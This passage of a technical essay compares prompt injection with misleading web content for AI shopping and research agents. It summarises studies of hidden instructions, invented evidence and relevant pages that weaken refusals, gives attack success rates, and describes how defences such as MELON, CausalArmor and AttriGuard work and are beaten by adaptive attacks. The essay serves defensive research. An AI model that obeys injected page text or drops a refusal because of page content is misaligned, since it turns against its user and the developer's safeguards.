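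Most defences don't address a review that misleads by leaving out the slowdown. Each claim would pass a fact-check, and a quarantined model could answer every question about the review correctly. Limits on actions would allow the purchase. Capping the weight of each source helps if other reviewers noticed the slowdown and mentioned it. The agent can also search specifically for drawbacks, as well as checking the page's claims. A developer probably shouldn't try to block such reviews, since every review leaves something out.

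### A yes-or-no answer from a lying page

Suppose the planner uses a quarantined model to check whether a page reports that a certain antivirus program won a laboratory test. The page falsely reports that it did, so the quarantined model correctly returns "yes". The page has not overridden the user's instructions, and the output has the required format, but the planner now relies on a false claim.

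An attacker could get the same answer by hiding an instruction for the quarantined model to output yes. The planner receives one bit in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two methods. Separation has turned the injected instruction into a false value, and the remaining defences are those that deal with false values, such as checking other sources or voting. For this planner, injected instructions and misleading content are one problem, but a smaller one than OpenAI describes, because the planner sets the question and the attacker can influence only the answer.

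### SafeSearch

The cases show that either problem can in principle occur without the other. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured both on the same search agents. They used a language model to generate 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: injected instructions, misinformation, hidden advertising, biased content and harmful output. Each case paired an ordinary user question with one unreliable web page, which the researchers added to five genuine search results. If an agent searched more than once, the page appeared only in the first set of results. A model judged whether the final answer showed the intended harm, and people agreed with its safety verdicts more than 95% of the time.

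The tests covered 17 models in two simple kinds of agent. One used a fixed search, in which software searched for the user's exact words and gave the model the results. In the other, the model chose when to search and what to search for. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Risk | Fixed search | Model chooses its searches |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 72.9% | 61.4% |
| Hidden advertising | 65.3% | 45.1% |
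| Biased content | 62.3% | 47.7% |
| Harmful output | 58.8% | 47.0% |
| Injected instructions | 55.3% | 45.5% |

In tests of a deep-research agent with only five models, injected instructions succeeded 10.5% of the time and misinformation 57.1%. Success rates for the other three risks were between about 41% and 44%.

The difference between misinformation and injection in any one column is hard to interpret, because the two sets of cases involved different questions, pages and goals. Both sets also include only cases in which the attack had worked on a small model, Qwen3-8B, so the rates don't show how often such pages succeed in general.

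The changes between agents are better evidence, since each model faced the same cases in each agent. When Qwen3-8B chose its own searches, injections and misinformation each succeeded 81.1% of the time. In the deep-research agent, injections fell to 14.6%, but misinformation fell only to 64.4%. The pattern was similar for GPT-4.1-mini, where injections fell from 79.4% to 9.4% and misinformation from 90.6% to 77.2%. A change in the agent's design can evidently stop most injections without stopping most misinformation.

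Dong and colleagues suggest that longer research makes agents safer because they can compare sources and resolve conflicts. This doesn't explain why injections lost so much more of their effect than misleading content did. Perhaps agents doing longer research work from notes on the pages they have read, and those notes are more likely to keep a factual claim than an order.

Which attack succeeded more often depended on the model. When an updated version of Qwen3-235B chose its own searches, injections succeeded 63.3% of the time and misinformation 29.4%. For GPT-5, the figures were 0% and 8.3%. A model's resistance to one kind of attack therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance to the other.

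### Relevant pages that weaken refusals

Some pages affect an agent without giving it instructions or saying anything false. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested this in a set of experiments called AgentREVEAL, using 320 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark. Eight open-weight models answered each request either directly or after fetching a real, unaltered web page on the same subject. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

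The average score was 1.80 without a page and 2.66 with one. Pages that would help with the request had the largest effect, but even the pages most opposed to it, which included safety warnings and disclaimers, raised the average to 2.25. Seven of the eight models scored higher with these opposing pages than without any page, and the increase was statistically reliable for five of them. One model that had refused to write a bomb threat wrote one after reading a page of emergency advice for fire wardens.

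Pages on unrelated subjects had no such effect, with an average of 1.72. The harmful details in the answers were often missing from the pages, and hiding the subject's keywords made the models refuse again. The researchers infer that a relevant page brings out harmful knowledge the model already has.

These pages weaken the model's resistance to a harmful request the user made, so they undermine the developer's safety policy rather than override the user. Checking the page's claims wouldn't help, because a safety warning can be entirely accurate. A filter that read the pages alone flagged 18.8% of the most opposed ones, and there is little reason for it to flag more. Fetching the page in an earlier turn, before the model saw the harmful request, reduced the average score from 2.66 to 2.44, still well above the score with no page.

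The effect was much smaller on most commercial models. Opposed pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than a tenth of a point, though they raised those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. Opposed pages may also differ from other pages in length or publisher. The experiments concerned harmful requests, so a relevant page might not distort an ordinary purchase in the same way. Still, the results show that blocking injected instructions and false claims wouldn't cover every way a page can change an agent's behaviour.

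### The same goal by instruction and by false claim

Researchers could test this directly by running two attacks with the same goal, one using an injected instruction and the other a false claim, against the same defences. If each defence reduced both attacks' success rates by a similar proportion, developers could treat injected instructions and misleading content as one problem in practice.

The closest available comparison comes from the study by Chen and colleagues, who asked 13 models for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology. In one pair of conditions, the attacker hid text in a web page where software would extract it but a human visitor wouldn't see it. The hidden text instructed the agent in one condition and presented invented evidence in the third person in the other. The visible page, the hiding places and the product the attacker wanted recommended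 were the same.

Across 13 models with 44 questions each, the instruction succeeded in 2 of 572 cases (0.3%) and the invented evidence in 14 (2.4%). Eight of those 14 successes came from one model, Gemini-3-Flash, on which the instruction succeeded once. A difference of eight to one would be unlikely to arise by chance if only one model had been tested, but this was the largest gap among the 13, and neither version succeeded on eight of the others.

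The researchers explain the gap by saying that safety training teaches models to recognise and refuse explicit instructions, while invented evidence leads the model to draw the attacker's conclusion itself. Results from their other attacks support this. A single page from a fake institution succeeded 14.2% of the time, three apparently independent pages that agreed 24.8%, and a chain of pages citing one another 37.2%. However, these attacks had no matching versions with instructions.

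The study also provides little evidence on whether the same defences work against both injected instructions and misleading content. A prompt that warned about injections and misinformation reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini-3-Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. But without the prompt, the hidden instruction had succeeded only once across these three models, so there was almost nothing for the prompt to reduce.

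A better test would also vary the kind of action the attacker wants. Wang, Xiang and colleagues distinguish attacks that add an action from attacks that redirect one the agent would take anyway. For the antivirus purchase, that gives four versions of the attacker's page:

- an order to send the card details to an outside address, as in case A;
- a false claim that the shop now verifies cards at that address;
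- an order to choose the invented product;
- a false claim that the invented product won a laboratory test, as in case B.

Trained resistance should work better against the two orders than against the two lies. Separation and limits on actions should protect the card details from both the order and the lie, but do much less to protect the choice of product from either. If those were the results, whether injected instructions and misleading content are one problem or two would depend on the defence. A developer who trains the model would need to distinguish orders from lies, while one who restricts the agent's actions would need to distinguish actions the page adds from choices it distorts.

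## How to measure a page's influence and how much is acceptable

An antivirus agent that reviews couldn't influence would be useless, so a developer can't require zero influence everywhere. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on AgentPI, where the right next step depends on what the agent reads, and found that none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. A developer needs a way to measure influence before deciding how much to allow.

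### A definition and a worked example

Let r stand for everything the agent has except one source: the user's request, the developer's instructions and the other nine pages. Let P(a | x, r) be the probability of action a when the source contains text x. The influence of the source is the largest change that replacing its text can make:

influence = max over x and x′ of TV(P(· | x, r), P(· | x′, r))

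TV is again the total variation distance, which here is half the sum of the differences in the actions' probabilities:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_a |P(a) − Q(a)|

Suppose the shop sells two programs under $60, an established one and the attacker's. With an honest page at step 3, the agent buys the established program in 95% of runs and the attacker's in 5%. With the attacker's page, the shares are 35% and 65%. The distance between the two distributions is ½ × (0.60 + 0.60) = 0.60. If no other text on the page would make this distance larger, the page's influence on the purchase is 0.60.

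This number limits what an attacker can gain, because rewriting the page can't change the probability of any outcome by more than 0.60. But the definition treats good and bad changes alike. If a developer capped the influence at 0.10, an attacker could make the agent at most 10 percentage points more likely to buy a bad program, but a page with a genuine malware warning could also make the agent at most 10 points less likely to buy it.

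Testing can only show that the influence is at least a certain size, since nobody can try every text. Chance also adds error. With 100 runs for each page, the estimate of 0.60 would have a margin of error of about 0.10. The result also depends on which actions the tester counts. A page that raises the chance that the agent sends out card details from zero to 1% has an influence of 0.01 on that action, yet most users would mind this more than an influence of 0.60 on the agent's next search.

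Some of the earlier defences set limits of this kind. When a vote has a wide enough lead, no single page can change the winner. Restricted answers limit how many courses of action a page can cause, and labels at sinks prevent untrusted text from causing certain actions without approval.

### Noninterference

Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, requires exactly zero influence on whatever the system protects. Any two runs that differ only in a secret must look the same to an outside observer. When the system is protecting an action from untrusted text, any two runs that differ only in that text must produce the action with the same probability.

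Comparing pairs of runs can reveal leaks that a system misses when it tracks data through a single run. Garby and colleagues give an example in which CaMeL should keep a bank balance secret. The program overwrites a variable only if the balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the program overwrites it, so the variable stays public when the balance is high, and the program can send the attacker an email that depends on the variable.

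Useful agents violate noninterference by design. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's availability, whoever sends them. The user wants this, but the assistant violates noninterference because its reply depends on private data. The antivirus agent does too, because its purchase depends on untrusted reviews. Developers can write exceptions, such as endorsement for untrusted text and declassification for secrets. But someone has to write a release policy for each task, and that policy describes what the agent may disclose, not what an injection adds.

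### Relative security

Dongol's alternative uses the task itself as the policy. It compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor (the software that allows or denies each tool call), but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever an injection lets an attacker tell apart two possible values of the user's secret data, some input would also let the attacker tell them apart in the reference agent.

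In one example, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker's email orders the agent to send the calendar without requesting a meeting, and the agent obeys. A genuine meeting request would have revealed everything the attacker learned, so the agent is relatively secure against this injection. In a second example, the agent also holds a private reset code from another task, and it obeys an email that orders it to include the code. The agent fails this time because no email would make the reference agent send the code. An attack success rate would probably count both injections as successes, since the model obeyed a stranger each time.

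The same comparison shows a weakness in some approval requests. If Alice approves one use of the email tool, an injection can use that approval to send her private data before the agent sends her reply. Approving the exact message limits the injection to sending that message. Someone who can see when the agent sends messages may still learn whether the private data matches the approved text.

### Withdrawing tools at the first untrusted read

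Dongol proves that a simple rule is enough for relative security. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, and never gives those tools back. An injected call can only come after that read, so the monitor denies it and the attacker sees nothing. The reference agent takes all the other steps too. The result holds for every plan, whichever texts the model mistakes for instructions, under these assumptions:

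- An injection the model obeys makes a single tool call. It doesn't run a longer program.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so a secret or an answer from the monitor can't affect when it obeys.
- Trusted software runs the plan, and every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor.
- A denied call has no effect that the attacker can see.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. The proof doesn't count a difference in the number of messages as a leak by itself.
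- The run eventually ends. If it may continue for ever, the model must not be able to go on obeying injections for ever.

The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked the proof, so the main question is whether the assumptions hold for a real agent. They don't hold, for example, if the agent carries memory between sessions or uses a browser that the monitor doesn't control.

After the agent reads a stranger's email, the monitor has to withdraw the email tool before the agent reads a secret. Otherwise, an injection in that email can make the agent send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. Restoring the tool later in the same context is also unsafe, because the stranger's text is still there. Dongol's version for repeated tasks restores tools only when the agent starts a new session with an empty context.

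This rule would severely restrict the antivirus agent. A web address can carry data, so the monitor would have to stop the agent from fetching new pages after it read the first review. The agent could download all ten pages before the model read any of them, but then it couldn't follow an unexpected lead. The monitor would also have to block payments if an injection could call the payment tool. Relative security doesn't measure these losses, because the reference agent works under the same monitor. Even a monitor that denied every call would pass, so Dongol advises developers to check task completion separately.

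### What relative security leaves out

Relative security covers only leaks. If a page gets the agent to cancel an order or buy a bad program, but the attacker learns no secret as a result, the agent can still satisfy relative security. The measure therefore addresses the theft of card details in case A but not the purchase in case B.

The test also doesn't measure how much an injection reveals. Suppose the plan lets a stranger guess a four-digit PIN once and learn whether the guess is right, but an injection makes the agent send the whole PIN. For any two PINs, a stranger could guess one and tell from the answer which was correct. The reference agent can therefore reveal every distinction that the injection reveals, so the agent passes. But the injection gives the attacker the PIN, whereas a wrong guess would rule out only one of 10,000. Dongol defines a stricter version, in which the attacker's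 input to the reference agent can't depend on the secret, and the agent in this example fails it.

The comparison also requires a plan that is complete before the agent reads untrusted text. A typical deep-research agent chooses each step as it goes, so there is no reference agent to compare it with.

### Rerunning the agent with inputs removed

A developer can estimate influence without a fixed plan by running the agent a second time with part of its input removed or masked. MELON (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a defence that Nasr and colleagues later broke, flags tool calls that stay nearly the same when the user's request is masked. In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack from 80.41% to 68.04%, and roughly doubled the cost of model calls.

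MELON raised nine false alarms with GPT-4o, all on tasks in which the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a website. The MELON paper regards these cases as real security risks. Of the 66 missed attacks it examined, about 73% worked through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON can't detect these attacks because it compares only tool calls.

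Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove the user's request and each tool result in turn. For a proposed action Y and a part X of the context C, they calculate

Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X).

CausalArmor compares how much a web page and the user's request each support an agent's action, and it runs only before actions such as sending or writing. It calculates each score from probabilities estimated by a small model, then divides by the length of the action's text so that long and short tool calls are comparable. If the page supports the action more than the request does, CausalArmor removes instructions from the page, deletes the reasoning the agent wrote after reading it, and lets the agent choose again. Kim and colleagues report near-zero attack success on two benchmarks, with speed and task completion close to those of an undefended agent.

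In case B, however, the user's request also supports the purchase. Suppose the chance of buying the attacker's program falls from 65% to 5% without the attacker's page, and to 0.1% without the user's request. If we use natural logarithms and skip the division by length, which is the same for both, the page scores 2.6 and the request 6.5. Because the request scores higher, CausalArmor with no extra margin would allow the purchase.

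### AttriGuard and adaptive attacks

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, try to separate a page's evidence from its power to steer the agent. They define the page's "control effect" on a tool call as

log p − log p₀,

where p is the probability of the call with the original pages, and p₀ is its probability if the pages still provided evidence but no longer steered the agent. Such pages don't exist, so AttriGuard approximates them by rewriting the originals. It turns computer-readable structures into ordinary sentences and commands into reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. A stricter setting also weakens the reasons a page gives for an action. The agent then repeats its latest step with the rewritten text and the same earlier actions. AttriGuard blocks a tool call that doesn't reappear in a suitable form.

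On AgentDojo, AttriGuard stopped nearly all the fixed attacks with four models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no attack, the agent completed 67.39% of its tasks with AttriGuard and 38.04% with CaMeL. Under one of the attacks, each task took about 32 seconds with AttriGuard, 165 with CaMeL and 11 without a defence.

He and colleagues then adapted their attacks to each defence, using a version of Nasr and colleagues' method on 61 cases with up to 200 attempts each. The attacks succeeded in 81.97% of cases against MELON, compared with 6.56% against AttriGuard on Gemini and 9.84% on Llama. This is better evidence than the fixed attacks provide, but the sample is so small that 6.56% is consistent with a true rate of up to about 16%. The adaptive tests also used the stricter setting, which reduced task completion by about three percentage points in a separate comparison.

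AttriGuard isn't meant to cover attacks that work only through text, or cases where the user lets untrusted content fully determine the action the attacker wants. It probably wouldn't stop case B, because a rewritten page would still report the laboratory test, and the agent could choose the same product again.

Researchers with access to a model's internal states can edit those states instead of its input. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found that researchers can tell from these states whether a text is an instruction and still not know which edit would change the agent's next action. Some edits at the injected text, or just before the action, reduced attack success, while edits at random positions had little effect. The edits that worked transferred poorly between channels, so editing internal states isn't yet a general way to measure influence.

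### Two pages with the same false claim

Removing one page at a time can hide the influence of two pages that agree. Suppose two of the attacker's pages claim that the same product won the laboratory test. The agent buys it in 65% of runs with both pages, 60% with either one alone, and 5% with neither. Removing one page lowers the probability by 5 percentage points, so each page seems nearly harmless, but removing both lowers it by 60 points. In CausalArmor's formula, before the adjustment for length, each page scores log(0.65/0.60), or 0.08, while the pair would score 2.6.

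The definition at the start of this section can have the same problem, because it holds everything else fixed, including the second false page. Treating both pages as one source would solve this, but the developer would have to know that they share an author. Testing every pair among ten pages takes 45 comparisons, and testing every possible group takes 1,023.

Measuring influence by removing one page at a time can also overstate the pages' combined influence. If one page supplies test scores and another supplies prices, removing either may completely change what the agent buys. Each page would then have an influence of 1, so the influences of several pages don't add up to a fixed total that a developer could divide among them.

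Removing a page also doesn't show what its owner could do by rewriting it. A page about an unrelated subject may have no effect today but a large one tomorrow if its owner adds a false recall notice. Developers can remove pages from a past run to learn why the agent did something, but to limit future attacks they have to consider everything a page could contain.

### Influence without authority

Even an accurate measure of influence doesn't show whether that influence is legitimate. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't supply her account number. The agent gets the number from a banking tool. The tool's answer has to influence the transfer, but the tool has no authority to choose a different recipient.

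The researchers built 24 cases of this kind and used their own reconstruction of CausalArmor's score to compare what happened when the needed value came from the user and when it came from a legitimate tool. The user's permission and the agent's action stayed the same. In all 24 cases, and with both scoring models, getting the value from the tool moved the score towards the range that indicates an attack. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the action with an unauthorised one did. Any threshold that never flagged a legitimate action missed most of the unauthorised ones.

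They also tested AttriGuard on these cases, and it blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, though the difference could be due to chance. More of the unauthorised actions passed the rerun and so skipped the stricter check that follows. In a separate live test, however, AttriGuard reduced the rate of unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9% when outside text conflicted with the user's request. The 24 cases were constructed to isolate this problem, so they don't show how often it occurs in practice, but they are good evidence that a developer shouldn't treat high influence as proof of an attack.

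### A source that should decide alone

Sometimes one page should settle a question. If a smoke alarm's manufacturer announces a recall on its own website, an agent shouldn't wait for reviewers to agree. An anonymous comment about the same recall should have much less influence, even if it uses the same words.

Ahad and colleagues judge influence by what the user authorised. Two other groups also set limits by authority. In MetaPI, Wang, Xiang and colleagues ask what an author is entitled to decide, and Zheng and colleagues restrict which source may fill each part of an action. On this view, the manufacturer's page can have complete influence over whether the agent believes in the recall, but none over which replacement it buys. The laboratory can settle which product won its test, but not whether the user needs that product.

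The user can also give a source authority over the agent, and researchers disagree about whether a defence should then raise an alarm. MELON's designers want an alarm when a user tells an agent to carry out whatever an outside list contains. AttriGuard excludes such cases from its goals because the user has already authorised the list to decide. If the list is the user's own, an alarm is mostly a nuisance, but if strangers can edit it, the user may not have realised how much they were authorising.

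A rule based on authority works only if the agent can identify the source. The agent therefore shouldn't rely on a page's own claim about who published it, or reach the supposed authority only through a link on the page it is checking. Even a genuine site can be wrong or compromised. Pandey and colleagues' proof about facts with a single source means that no rule for weighing pages can remove this risk, so a developer has to accept it or confirm the information another way.

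### Stakes and actions that can't be undone

Whether to accept that risk depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. Yang and colleagues' training uses a threshold of λ/(1 + λ) for answering, which also works for actions if λ is the loss from acting on a false claim divided by the benefit of acting on a true one.

Suppose that cancelling the smoke alarm needlessly costs the user $20, while keeping a faulty one would do $2,000 of expected harm. The agent should then act on the notice if it is more than about 1% likely to be true. For the antivirus purchase, suppose the program the page calls the winner would be worth $10 more to the user than the established one if the claim were true, but would do $1,000 of damage if it were false. The agent should then buy it only if the claim is more than about 99% likely to be true. With these invented amounts, one page might properly decide the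 cancellation but not the purchase. The probability can also fall once attackers learn the rule. If agents act on any recall notice that is more than 1% likely to be true, a company's competitors have a reason to publish false ones.

OpenAI concentrates its controls on sinks, and Kim and colleagues reserve CausalArmor's check for "high-stakes or irreversible" actions. Both approaches take the stakes into account. The agent stays fast because it can read and search without checks, but a page can still steer it towards more of the attacker's pages.

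Kim and colleagues put high stakes and irreversibility in one category, but they don't always go together. A $3 payment to a scammer is small, but the user may never get it back. If the agent cancels an expensive order, the cancellation may be easy to reverse for an hour. The agent can't make card details secret again after sending them, although the bank can replace the card. Developers can sometimes make an action easier to undo, for example by leaving a product in the basket until the user has looked at it, but this helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. In case B, a refund would return the $60 but wouldn't reverse anything the program had already done to the user's computer.

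A developer can combine these limits by letting the same page influence some actions more than others. An anonymous comment about a recall could be enough to make the agent search the manufacturer's website, since a search takes little effort, but the agent would cancel the order only if it found a recall notice there. The comment therefore has no influence on the order if the manufacturer has announced no recall. If there is a recall, the comment may determine whether the order is cancelled, because the agent might never have looked without it.
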